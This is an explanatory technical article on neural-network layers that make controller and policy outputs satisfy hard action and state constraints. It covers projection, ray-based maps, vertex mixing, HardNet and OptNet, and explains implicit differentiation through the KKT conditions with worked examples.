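# Neural network layers that enforce constraints on the actions of controllers and policies

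## What does it mean to build a constraint into a controller?

A controller, such as a thermostat or cruise control, monitors a physical system and sets what its motors, brakes or valves do next. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers from equations, but researchers now also train neural networks for the job, mainly because a network can learn a task by trial and error when nobody can write down the rules for it. However, an ordinary network outputs whatever its weights produce, which could be a torque that strips a gearbox or an acceleration that sends a car into the one ahead.

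A constraint layer builds the constraint into the network's architecture. It is a final layer that converts whatever the earlier layers compute into an output within a stated limit. Its operations are differentiable, so the network can still train by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to improve a numerical score.

### States, actions and learning from reward

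Machine-learning researchers call this kind of controller a policy. A policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps a system's state to an action. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the action is the list of numbers that the controller can set. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes under an action.

In one small example from *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), a simulated robot arm with two ten-centimetre links moves in a plane and has to bring its tip to a target without touching a round obstacle. The state includes the elbow angle, the joint speeds, and the positions of the target and the obstacle relative to the tip. The action is how far each joint should turn in the next hundredth of a second. The policy, which maps the state to the action, is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

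Nobody tells the network which angles are right. In reinforcement learning the policy acts, and after each action the environment returns a number, the reward. The arm loses points in proportion to its distance from the target, gains two points at each step on which the tip is within three centimetres of it, and loses a larger number on a collision. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible:

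$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

The difficulty is that the learning algorithm has no formula for the dynamics, so it cannot differentiate $J$ directly. Many algorithms get round this with a second network, the critic, which learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The critic is differentiable, so it supplies the missing slope. For a policy $\mu_\theta$ that outputs one definite action in each state, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, write the resulting policy gradient as

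$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\Big]$$

The first factor is the change in expected return when the action changes a little. The second is the change in the action when the weights change a little. Anything that sits between the weights and the final action enters the second factor, and this is why a constraint layer has to be differentiable. (Policies that output a probability distribution over actions have a similar formula.)

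A controller that learns by trial and error will try some bad actions. These are harmless on a simulated robot arm but can break a real one, which is much of the reason for wanting limits that hold from the start of training.

### Limits on actions and limits on states

A torque limit constrains only the action, so one can check a proposed torque against the motor's data sheet without predicting what the machine will do next. Most of the limits people care about, such as not hitting a wall, constrain the state. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives examples: temperatures and pressures in a data centre's cooling plant must stay below their thresholds, and a self-driving car must keep its distance from obstacles. A controller cannot set these quantities directly, so it must choose actions that keep them in range.

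Sometimes simple subtraction turns a limit on the state into a limit on the action. Pham and colleagues cap the speed of each joint, and since the action is the angle turned in one time step, this becomes a fixed cap on the action. They also limit each joint's position. If the elbow may not pass 3.14 radians and is now at 3.10, the next action may add at most 0.04. The feasible set, which is the set of actions allowed in a given state, therefore changes as the arm moves, but it can be computed from the current joint angles.

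Constraints are harder to enforce when a system has momentum, because the controller may have to act well before it reaches a limit. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed, and its action is its acceleration. At 10 m/s, the cart needs two seconds and ten metres to stop. If it is thirty metres from the wall at that speed, nearly any action is safe for the next tenth of a second. At ten metres, full braking is the only acceptable action, even though the wall is still far away. At nine metres, the cart has not yet broken any limit, but no permitted action can prevent a crash.

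So the controller has to account for the wall well before reaching it, and how long before depends on the brakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe in a state if, after taking it, the controller can still satisfy the safety constraints forever. The same idea defines a safe set of states, and the controller should keep the system inside it. For the cart, these are the states with enough room left to stop. Control barrier functions turn such a set into a condition on each action, translating constraints on states into constraints on controls (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021, *BarrierNet*).

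The problem statement should include both kinds of limit. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) defines the problem as finding the policy with the highest return among those that keep every state in the safe set and every input within the actuators' range, at every step and from every starting state of interest. Without the input limit, the cart problem becomes trivial, because a cart with unlimited brakes can stop anywhere.

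### Hard and soft constraints

A constraint is hard if every output of the network satisfies it by construction. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) formally requires the network's output to lie in $P(x)$, the set of allowed outputs for input $x$, for all inputs and all values of the weights $\theta$. Because this covers all weights, the network satisfies the constraint before training, when its weights are random, and still satisfies it if training fails. The network may do its task badly, but its outputs stay within the limit, so training can be devoted to improving task performance.

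A soft constraint is a limit that training only encourages, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so the trained policy may still break it. The designer has to guess how large to make the penalty. In the arm experiment, with a penalty of 20 points per collision, the policy never learned to avoid the obstacle, because reaching the bonus quickly was worth an occasional crash. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the arm crashed less often but stayed near its starting pose instead of reaching for the targets.

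Other methods replace the fixed penalty with an explicit limit on the total cost that the policy runs up on average. This is tidier, but an average is still an average: Dalal and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy a limit in expectation and break it in particular states. They add that a penalty works only after the policy has incurred it, so an agent has to violate the constraint a good many times before it learns to stop. For a data centre or a car that objection seems to me-

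rit more weight than any complaint about tuning, because there the violations are the damage.

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Pinet*, acknowledge that penalties can handle nearly any constraint, but object that a penalty doesn't guarantee the constraint will hold after training and can change the solution of the original problem, however carefully it is tuned. Enforcing a hard constraint requires more in advance, because the designer must describe the feasible set exactly, in a form that a layer can compute with, and the set must never be empty.

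A layer's guarantee holds only as far as its model of the system is accurate. Dalal and colleagues use a learned model to predict the next temperature or distance, and their layer enforces the limit on that prediction. They report no violations in their simulations, but the real value can still go out of range if the model is wrong.

Below, "soft" refers to limits that a policy learns to respect, but control theorists use the word a little differently. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes a cruise control whose driver has requested a higher speed than that of the car in front. The controller cannot hold that speed and also keep a safe gap, so it treats the gap as a hard constraint and the speed target as a soft one. It relaxes the speed target at each moment by as much as necessary, and no training is involved.

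### The simplest hard constraint

Most neural policies already contain one hard constraint. Their last layer passes each raw output $z_i$ through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by the largest allowed action:

$$a_i=a_i^{\max}\tanh(z_i)$$

If a controller passes each raw output through a tanh and multiplies the result by $a_i^{\max}$, no choice of weights can push $a_i$ outside the range from $-a_i^{\max}$ to $a_i^{\max}$. Kasaura and colleagues call this squashing. It suits what they call box constraints, a separate range for each component of the action, which nearly every standard benchmark task in continuous control has. The drawback is that gradients become small near the limits. At a raw output of 3, the action has reached 99.5% of its maximum and the slope of the tanh is about 0.01, so the weights that produce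 that output learn slowly.

Squashing fails when a limit ties several components together. Suppose two motors can each deliver 10 newton-metres and share a power supply. Mechanical power is torque times joint speed, summed over the joints, so a power cap limits a weighted sum of the torques, with the joint speeds as weights. If both joints turn at one radian per second and the supply gives 15 watts, the torques must satisfy $a_1+a_2\le 15$. Squashing still allows 9.9 for each, a total of 19.8.

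The hyperbolic tangent fails here because it acts on one component at a time, so the actions it can reach always fill a rectangle, and the power limit cuts a corner off that rectangle. Shrinking the rectangle to 7.5 for each motor removes the violations, but it also removes the legal pair of 10 and 5. Squashing the first torque and then capping the second at whatever remains works for a single limit of this kind. With several overlapping limits, though, a first torque that looks acceptable can leave no allowed value for the second. The boundary also moves when the joints change speed, because the weights in the sum change with them. A layer that enforces such limits correctly has to handle all the torques at once and take the current state as an input.

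### Inside the policy or outside it

A constraint layer corrects bad actions as the last step of the policy, and the policy gradient passes through it. A safety filter makes the same correction outside the policy, and no gradient passes through it.

Suppose the network proposes to accelerate the cart at 2 m/s², and the correction changes this to braking at 5 m/s². The cart brakes equally hard whether a filter or a layer makes the correction, but the learning problem differs. With a filter, the learning algorithm records acceleration as the policy's action and treats the filter as part of the cart's dynamics, so it has to learn the filter's effect from experience. With a layer, braking is the policy's own output, and the gradient includes the sensitivity of the corrected action to the proposed one.

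Markgraf and colleagues note that a filter leaves the learning algorithm, and any theory that goes with it, unchanged, whereas a layer requires extra computation to differentiate the correction. But Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, warn that a separate filter's corrections can be short-sighted, with unpredictable effects later on. In their numerical experiments, two differentiable designs performed better than a separate filter.

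The evidence for this is mixed. In the simulated robotics tasks of Kasaura and colleagues, a plain baseline that treated the correction as part of the environment did about as well as the specialized algorithms, and layers that solve an optimization problem did not beat it. Markgraf and colleagues offer a likely reason, action aliasing. The correction maps many disallowed actions to the same allowed one, which makes them indistinguishable during learning. They found that this hurts layers more than filters, but that layers match filters, or outperform them in some environments, once training includes a remedy.

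### How the idea developed

Control theorists had the main ingredient before machine-learning researchers took it up. Ames and colleagues, building on their own earlier conference papers, computed each action by solving a quadratic program, which minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints. A control barrier function supplied the safety constraint. In 2017 Amos and Kolter showed in *OptNet* how to make a quadratic program a trainable layer of a network, and in one demonstration the network learned the rules of four-by-four Sudoku from solved examples alone. Later that year Pham and colleagues attached such a layer to a reinforcement-learning policy and ran it on an industrial arm. In 2018 Dalal and colleagues replaced the solver with a formula that takes three lines of code, assuming that at most one constraint matters at a time. In 2021 Xiao and colleagues combined the two lines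 of work by putting barrier functions inside a trainable quadratic program. Much of the work since then has aimed at greater speed and wider classes of constraint. *HardNet* (2024) introduced a closed-form layer for constraints that are linear in the output and vary with the input, with a proof that the layer does not restrict which constraint-respecting functions the network can approximate. The layer of Grontas and colleagues finds the nearest allowed output by a fast iteration that runs on graphics processors. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) maps outputs strictly inside the feasible set while keeping distinct proposals distinct. Also in 2026, Chung and Kousik handled feasible sets made of several separate pieces, and Yun and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor aircraft, with a ten-dimensional state. *CALOS* (2026), also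 for quadrotors, is a layer that needs little enough computation to run at every time step in thousands of simulated copies of the aircraft at once.

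## How can a layer turn any network output into an allowed action?

The simplest rule for a constraint layer is to change the network's output as little as possible. If the raw output $z$ already lies in the feasible set $\mathcal{A}_s$ for the current state $s$, the layer passes it on. Otherwise the layer returns the allowed action nearest to $z$. Kasaura and colleagues write this closest-point projection as an optimization problem:

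$$P_s(z)=\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_s}\lVert a-z\rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and "arg min" for the action at which that distance is smallest.

### The nearest action under one linear constraint

With a single linear constraint, the solution to the problem is a one-line formula. The constraint $g^\top a\le b$ limits a weighted sum of the action's components, with weights $g$, to at most $b$. For the two motors on a shared power supply, $g$ holds the joint speeds and $b$ is the available power in watts.

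Suppose $z$ exceeds the cap by $e=g^\top z-b$. The nearest allowed action must lie on the boundary, because from any point strictly inside the set one could step towards $z$ and get closer. So the layer has to lower the weighted sum by exactly $e$, in the shortest possible move. Moving sideways, parallel to the boundary, adds distance without lowering the sum, which leaves only the direction $-g$. A step of $-t\,g$ lowers the sum by $t\lVert g\rVert^2$, so $t=e/\lVert g\rVert^2$. A maximum with zero covers the case in which $z$ was allowed all along:

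$$P(z)=z-\frac{\max(0,\;g^\top z-b)}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

Suppose the constraint is $a_1+a_2\le 2$ and the network outputs $(2,1)$. The sum exceeds the cap by 1, and $\lVert g\rVert^2=2$, so the layer subtracts 0.5 from each component and returns $(1.5,\,0.5)$. If the network outputs $(3,2)$, the excess is 3, so the layer subtracts 1.5 from each component and again returns $(1.5,\,0.5)$. The layer maps every output on the line through these points, from the boundary outwards, to $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which is a simple example of action aliasing.

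### Why several constraints usually need a solver

If the example also requires $a_2\ge 1$, the output $(2,1)$ still violates only the cap on the sum. Correcting the sum gives $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which violates the new requirement. Raising $a_2$ back to 1 gives $(1.5,\,1)$, which exceeds the cap again, by half as much as before. Each further round halves the excess but never removes it. The nearest allowed action is $(1,1)$, where both limits hold with equality.

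If we knew in advance that both limits would bind, we could just solve two equations. In general we don't know which limits will bind, and ten limits allow 1,024 combinations, so a solver has to find the right one. The problem is a quadratic program if the constraints are linear, and a more general convex program if they form curved convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. *HardNet* points out that the layer has to solve such a problem for every sample, and again after every weight update during training. Training also requires passing gradients back through the solution.

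For some sets, the nearest point can be found without a numerical search. For a box, clipping each component to its range gives the nearest point. For an output outside a ball, the nearest point is where the straight line to the centre meets the surface. An ellipse does need a numerical search. Grontas and colleagues write a complicated convex set as the intersection of two sets that are each easy to project onto, then iterate between them using a more careful method than the back-and-forth above.

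Kasaura and colleagues observe that a learned policy doesn't inherently need the layer to return the nearest allowed action, because training can adjust the raw outputs to suit whatever the layer does with them. A designer can therefore use any differentiable map into the feasible set and choose one that needs little computation.

### Moving along a ray to an interior point

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*, train an airport security policy that assigns each arriving passenger a probability of going to each team of screeners. A hard bound on risk adds one linear constraint per method of attack. They judged that solving a quadratic program to enforce these constraints in every training step would be too slow for action spaces of realistic size, so they used a faster method they call alpha-projection.

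The map needs a point $c$ inside the feasible set. An allowed output stays as it is. A disallowed one moves in a straight line towards $c$ until it reaches the set. For linear constraints $g_i^\top a\le b_i$ the stopping point has a closed form:

$$a=c+\alpha\,(z-c),\qquad \alpha=\min\Big\{1,\;\min_{i:\,g_i^\top(z-c)>0}\frac{b_i-g_i^\top c}{g_i^\top(z-c)}\Big\}$$

Each fraction is the share of the line from $c$ to $z$ that can be covered before reaching limit $i$, and the smallest fraction determines how far the layer can move from $c$ toward $z$. With $m$ limits and $n$ components, the computation takes on the order of $mn$ multiplications and no iteration. Kasaura and colleagues extend the map to elliptical sets.

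Alpha-projection still merges all the disallowed outputs that lie on one ray. Kasaura and colleagues avoid this with radial squashing, which applies the familiar tanh along the ray. If $w$ is the point where the ray from $c$ through $z$ crosses the boundary, the layer returns

$$a=c+\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert z-c\rVert}{\lVert w-c\rVert}\right)(w-c)$$

The layer maps an output far outside the boundary to a point just inside it, and a farther output to a point slightly closer to the boundary. The drawback is that it also moves outputs that were already allowed.

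*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* works on the same principle but also covers sets that stretch to infinity in some directions, where the ray may never meet a boundary. Let $q(z)$ be the alpha-projected action. The layer returns

$$p(z)=c+r\big(\lVert z-c\rVert^2\big)\,\big(q(z)-c\big)$$

where $r$ is a smooth function that rises from a positive value towards 1 without reaching it. One choice is $r(\rho)=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho/(\rho+\lambda)$, with constants $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and $\lambda>0$. Under these conditions the map is one-to-one and continuous, it covers the whole interior of the set, and its inverse is continuous as well.

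The table shows four outputs under $a_1+a_2\le 2$, with $c=(0,0)$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$.

| Raw output | Nearest point | Alpha-projection | Radial squashing | Soft-radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), allowed | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0.847, 0.423) | (0.778, 0.389) |
| (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.333, 0.667) | (1.207, 0.603) | (1.222, 0.611) |
| (3, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.184, 0.789) | (1.157, 0.771) |
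| (4, 2) | (2, 0) | (1.333, 0.667) | (1.327, 0.663) | (1.302, 0.651) |

The squashed versions never reach the boundary, where the best action lies in many control problems. The braking cart at ten metres, for example, has to brake at the full 5 m/s². Soft-radial projection approaches such an action only as the raw output grows without limit. With the constants above and raw outputs up to length 10, however, the gap can shrink to less than half a percent of the distance from $c$ to the boundary. The map also shifts outputs that were already allowed, so its designers intend it to be part of the network during training, not added later to correct a finished one.

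All these maps depend on the interior point $c$, which the designer has to supply for every state. As the cart nears the wall, its set of allowed accelerations shrinks, and $c$ must move with it. If the action is a single number, $c$ can be the midpoint of the allowed range. For linear constraints in several dimensions, Shah and colleagues use the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set, which takes a separate optimization to compute. Kasaura and colleagues found this slow enough that they stored each centre with the recorded experience and reused it in training. The position of $c$ also affects stability. The soft-radial paper proves a bound on how fast $q(z)$ can change, and this bound grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the distance from $c$ to the boundary. In a thin feasible set, a small change in the raw output can therefore change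 the action a lot.

How much computation a ray map takes therefore depends on how the designer describes the set. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) uses zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes such as boxes. If the set of safe actions is given as a zonotope, its centre is already known, and finding the boundary along the ray takes one linear program, whereas finding the nearest point takes one quadratic program. If only the safe states are given, the centre must be computed with a further program. One of the paper's two methods finds the nearest allowed action, continues through the set in the same direction, and takes the midpoint between entry and exit. This requires solving the projection that the ray was supposed to replace, so in this case the ray map helps with gradients but not with speed.

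The soft-radial layer is faster than nearest-point projection when the centre is easy to find. On an allocation task with 150 city zones and a cap on each, it took 0.89 milliseconds at inference, compared with 10.65 for the projection. The allowed sets in this task had a fixed shape, and the paper lists the extra work for constraints that change with the input as a limitation.

### Mixing known corner points

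A layer can also keep actions inside a convex polytope, a set bounded by flat faces, by computing each action as a weighted average of the polytope's corners, or vertices. Any such average with non-negative weights that sum to 1 lies in the polytope, and every point of the polytope can be written this way. The network outputs one number per vertex, and a softmax turns these numbers into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum. For the triangle with vertices $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give the action $(1,\,0.6)$.

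Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks*, apply this to limits on states by recomputing the vertices at every step and leaving the softmax unchanged. In their example, the next state is the current state plus the action, and both state components must stay between 0 and 1. From $(0.5,\,0.5)$, with actions that cannot be negative, the allowed actions form a square of side 0.5. After the action $(0.1,\,0.1)$, the square has side 0.4.

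Intersecting two polytopes given as lists of inequalities only requires joining the lists, but finding the vertices of the result can take a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues find them with rules designed by hand for each system, and leave high-dimensional systems to future work. The action in their pendulum task is a single torque, so there are only two vertices to find. A box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ vertices, which is 64 for a robot with six joints and over a million for one with twenty.

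Frerix, Nießner and Cremers (2019), in *Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations*, handled constraints of the form $Ga\le 0$ without averaging vertices. The actions that satisfy these constraints form a cone, and the layer adds up non-negative multiples of the cone's edges. If the result falls outside a box centred on zero, the layer divides it by its largest absolute component, which brings it into the box and keeps it in the cone. They computed the edges once, before training, and at test time their network ran up to a hundred times faster than one with a projection attached. They also tried softmax weights for general linear constraints, but training converged slowly, which they attributed to the softmax having almost no gradient once one weight dominates. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (2020) also uses vertices, and adds a similar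 layer for sectors of a circle.

### A closed form for several constraints at once

*HardNet* keeps the convenience of the one-constraint formula for several constraints by giving up the nearest point. It takes limits of the form $b^l\le Aa\le b^u$, where each row of the matrix $A$ is one weighted sum with a lower and an upper bound, and where $A$ and the bounds may depend on the state. The layer computes

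$$\mathcal{P}(z)=z+A^{+}\big[\max(0,\,b^l-Az)-\max(0,\,Az-b^u)\big],\qquad A^{+}=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$$

The bracket lists how far each weighted sum is out of range, and the pseudoinverse $A^{+}$ converts this list into a change of action. The change moves every out-of-range sum exactly to its bound and leaves the others unchanged, so correcting one violation cannot cause another.

In the earlier example, with $a_1+a_2\le 2$ and $a_2\ge 1$, the layer has to lower the sum by 1 from $(2,1)$ while keeping $a_2$ fixed. It therefore moves directly to $(1,1)$, which the repeated corrections only approached. From $(3,2)$ it lowers the sum by 3, again with $a_2$ fixed, and returns $(0,2)$. That action is 3 away from $(3,2)$, while the nearest allowed action, $(1,1)$, is 2.24 away.

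The formula requires that some allowed action exists and that the rows of $A$ are independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. $A$ can therefore have no more rows than the action has components, which is a tight restriction in control. With two motors, $A$ can have only two rows. The motors' torque ranges already use both, and the shared power cap would need a third. The paper uses a convex solver for such cases.

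On a test problem with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, the network with this layer took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for a plain network. A conventional optimizer took 1,182 milliseconds, though it was solving the whole task rather than just a projection.

### What universal approximation promises

A layer that always returned $(0,0)$ would satisfy many constraints but be useless. *HardNet* proves a theorem that rules out this problem for its layer. Networks are universal approximators if a large enough one can come as close as desired to any function in a broad class, such as the continuous functions on a bounded region. If the plain networks have this property, the same networks with the layer attached can approximate every function in the class that satisfies the constraints. Besides feasibility and independent rows, the theorem assumes that the inputs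 come from a closed and bounded set and that $A$ varies continuously with the input.

The argument is short. Let $f$ be a target that obeys the limits and $f_\theta$ a network close to it. Since $f$ is within every limit, $f_\theta$ can exceed a limit only by as much as it differs from $f$ in that weighted sum. The correction is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the error, and

$$\lVert \mathcal{P}(f_\theta)-f\rVert\le\big(1+\lVert A^{+}\rVert\,\lVert A\rVert\big)\,\lVert f_\theta-f\rVert$$

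The assumptions keep the factor in brackets bounded, so a small enough error before the layer means a small error after it.

This establishes only which functions the family of networks contains, not whether gradient descent will find the right weights or how large the network must be for a given accuracy. It also doesn't help much in choosing between layers, because *HardNet* proves a similar theorem for nearest-point projection onto any convex set, and the soft-radial paper proves one for its own map.

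Layers with the same guarantee can still train differently. On the allocation task with 150 zones, the network with nearest-point projection served 72% of ride demand, while the soft-radial network and one with an adapted version of *HardNet*'s correction each served 84%. In contrast, Frerix and colleagues found that projection did better: their cone layer came within 9% of the best possible error, and an ordinary network with a projection added after training came within 1%. They acknowledge that their test favoured the projection method because the network had to learn a projection.

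### Feasible sets that are not convex

The discussion so far has assumed convexity. Suppose an obstacle stands directly ahead of a car, so the allowed steering angles are at least 10 degrees to the left or right. Projection changes a raw output of 1 degree left to 10 degrees left, and 1 degree right to 10 degrees right. An output of exactly zero is equally near to both, so its projection is not unique. In general, every point has a unique nearest point in a closed set if and only if the set is convex.

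A ray map can work on some non-convex sets because, as Walter and colleagues note, it needs only a star-shaped set, meaning one that contains the straight segment from the centre to any allowed action. For example, if two pumps can each run at any level from 0 to 2, but never both above 1, the feasible set is L-shaped. The nearest allowed action to $(1.4,\,1.5)$ is $(1,\,1.5)$, and the nearest to $(1.5,\,1.4)$ is $(1.5,\,1)$, so a small change in the output makes the action jump. Moving each output along the ray towards the centre $(0.5,\,0.5)$ instead gives $(1,\,1.06)$ and $(1.06,\,1)$, which are close together.

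The steering problem has no such remedy. Its feasible set is in two pieces, and a continuous layer that accepts every raw output can reach only one of them, because a continuous map always sends a connected set to a connected set. A layer for such sets, which Chung and Kousik study, must include an abrupt switch between pieces. A hole in the middle of the set causes a milder problem, in that no continuous map can send the points in the hole to allowed actions while leaving every allowed action unchanged.

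For general curved constraints, *HardNet++* (2026) corrects the output step by step. It proves that the corrections converge to the feasible set under smoothness conditions, but not that they reach it within any fixed number of steps.

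## How can a network be trained through a layer that solves an optimization problem?

Standard deep-learning software can differentiate most of the closed-form maps above because they consist of ordinary arithmetic. A solver is harder to differentiate because it finds the nearest allowed action by repeated adjustment and returns it without a formula linking it to the network's raw output. Training needs that link to compute the policy gradient.

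In the forward pass of each training step, the network computes its raw output and the layer solves the optimization problem. The backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) with respect to the action, and multiplies by the derivative of each layer in turn until it reaches the weights. For an optimization layer, that derivative is how much the solution changes for a small change in the numbers that define the problem. Amos and Kolter compute it from the conditions that every solution must satisfy, so it doesn't depend on how the solver found the solution.

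### The conditions that a solution satisfies

Their layer, OptNet, solves quadratic programs of the form

$$\min_a\;\tfrac12 a^\top Qa+q^\top a\quad\text{subject to}\quad Aa=b,\;\;Ga\le h$$

The entries of $Q$, $q$, $A$, $b$, $G$ and $h$ are the problem's data, and earlier layers of the network can compute any of them. Nearest-point projection is the special case in which $Q$ is the identity matrix and $q=-z$, where $z$ is the raw output.

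A point solves such a problem exactly when it meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which Katyal (2024), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures*, sets out for convex problems in general. They attach a number called a multiplier to each constraint, $\lambda_i$ for an inequality and $\nu_j$ for an equality. For the quadratic program they are

$$\begin{aligned}
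&Qa^\star+q+A^\top\nu+G^\top\lambda=0\\
&Aa^\star=b,\quad Ga^\star\le h\\
&\lambda\ge 0\\
&\lambda_i\,(Ga^\star-h)_i=0\;\text{ for every } i
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, the pull of the objective and the push of the constraints cancel at the solution, and the multipliers measure how hard each constraint pushes. The second line requires the solution to satisfy the constraints. The third requires inequality constraints to push only inwards. The last line, complementary slackness, requires each inequality to have a zero multiplier or hold with equality, so a limit that the solution doesn't touch exerts no force.

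For the earlier raw output $(2,1)$ under $a_1+a_2\le2$, the nearest allowed action is $(1.5,\,0.5)$. The first condition becomes $(1.5,0.5)-(2,1)+\lambda(1,1)=0$, which gives $\lambda=0.5$. The multiplier is positive and the action's components sum to exactly 2, so all the conditions hold.

### Differentiating the conditions

Now change the raw output by a small amount $dz$. The solution moves by some $da$ and the multiplier by some $d\lambda$, and the new values must satisfy the same conditions. In the example, the balance of forces gives one equation per component and complementary slackness gives a third:

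$$\begin{aligned}
da_1+d\lambda&=dz_1\\
da_2+d\lambda&=dz_2\\
0.5\,(da_1+da_2)+0\cdot d\lambda&=0
\end{aligned}$$

The 0.5 in the last line is the multiplier, and the 0 is the room left under the limit. The two inequality conditions can be ignored because a positive multiplier stays positive under a small enough change.

The last equation forces $da_1+da_2=0$, so the action can only slide along the boundary. Adding the first two then gives $d\lambda=(dz_1+dz_2)/2$, and substituting this back gives

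$$\begin{bmatrix}da_1\\da_2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}dz_1\\dz_2\end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix of derivatives is the layer's Jacobian. It leaves the direction $(1,-1)$ unchanged, so the raw output $(2.1,\,0.9)$ becomes $(1.6,\,0.4)$. It maps the direction $(1,1)$ to zero, because $(2.1,\,1.1)$ projects to the same point as before, $(1.5,\,0.5)$. A gradient perpendicular to the boundary therefore never reaches the weights. A later section describes how this affects learning.

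With many constraints the calculation is the same, only larger. Writing $D(v)$ for the square matrix with the vector $v$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the system for a change in the raw output is

$$\begin{bmatrix}Q&G^\top&A^\top\\D(\lambda)G&D(Ga^\star-h)&0\\A&0&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}da\\d\lambda\\d\nu\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}dz\\0\\0\end{bmatrix}$$

Changes in the other data add terms on the right. The method is an application of the implicit function theorem. If equations $F(a,\theta)=0$ determine $a$ from $\theta$, and the matrix $\partial F/\partial a$ is invertible, then

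$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $F$ collects the KKT equations and $\theta$ the problem's data, and the approach goes by the name of implicit differentiation.

Backpropagation doesn't require the whole Jacobian. Software takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the action and solves the transposed system once with that vector on the right-hand side. The result contains the gradients with respect to all the problem's data. Suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of $a_1$ and doesn't depend on $a_2$. One solve then gives a gradient of $(0.5,\,-0.5)$ for the raw output and 0.5 for the limit. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 confirms the second value, because it moves the action to $(1.55,\,0.55)$ and raises the loss by 0.05. An earlier layer that computes the limit can therefore be trained with the rest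 of the network.

### How much computation the solve takes

OptNet's solver uses an interior-point method, which starts with rough values for the action and the multipliers and corrects them step by step until the KKT conditions hold to numerical precision. Each step involves solving a linear system, which the solver does by factorizing the system's matrix, or splitting it into simpler matrices that make the system easy to solve. The backward pass needs essentially the same matrix as the last step, so it can reuse that factorization. Factorizing takes time that grows with the cube of the problem's size, while solving with an existing factorization takes time that grows only with the square, so the backward pass adds almost no time to the forward pass.

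The forward pass is still slower than an ordinary layer's. Amos and Kolter wrote their solver to handle a batch of training examples at once on a graphics processor. It solved 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 inequalities in 0.18 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for Gurobi, a commercial solver that handled them one by one on a four-core processor. They put the practical limit at roughly 1,000 variables, and far fewer for real-time use.

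Training the problem's data is also less routine than training ordinary weights. Doubling a row of $G$ together with its entry in $h$ leaves the feasible set unchanged, so many changes to the data have no effect on the output. Amos and Kolter trained a layer to remove noise from a signal, a task for which engineers already have a good hand-designed optimization problem. The hand-designed problem had a test error of 16.5, a plain network had 29.8, and a layer that started from random data had 53.3. When the layer started from the hand-designed problem, training lowered the error to 14.4. A designer who already knows a machine's physical limits should presumably start from those too.

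### Where the derivative does not exist

Suppose the raw output is $(1.2,\,0.8)$, which is on the boundary. The projection doesn't change it, and the multiplier is zero. Moving the raw output slightly inwards moves the action by the same amount, but moving it slightly outwards doesn't change the action. The action therefore has a different slope on each side of the boundary, just as $\max(0,x)$, a function most neural networks already contain, does at $x=0$.

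At such a point, the multiplier and the room under the limit are both zero, so the row for that limit in the linear system is all zeros. The system still has solutions, but there are infinitely many, including the inward slope, the outward slope, and values far from both.

Amos and Kolter prove that if $Q$ is positive definite (the objective curves upwards in every direction) and the rows of $A$ are independent, the output has a derivative for all data except a set of measure zero, which randomly drawn data would fall in with probability zero. $Q$ is always positive definite for projection. With a purely linear objective, $Q$ is zero, and the solution can jump from one corner of the feasible set to another when the objective's coefficients change slightly.

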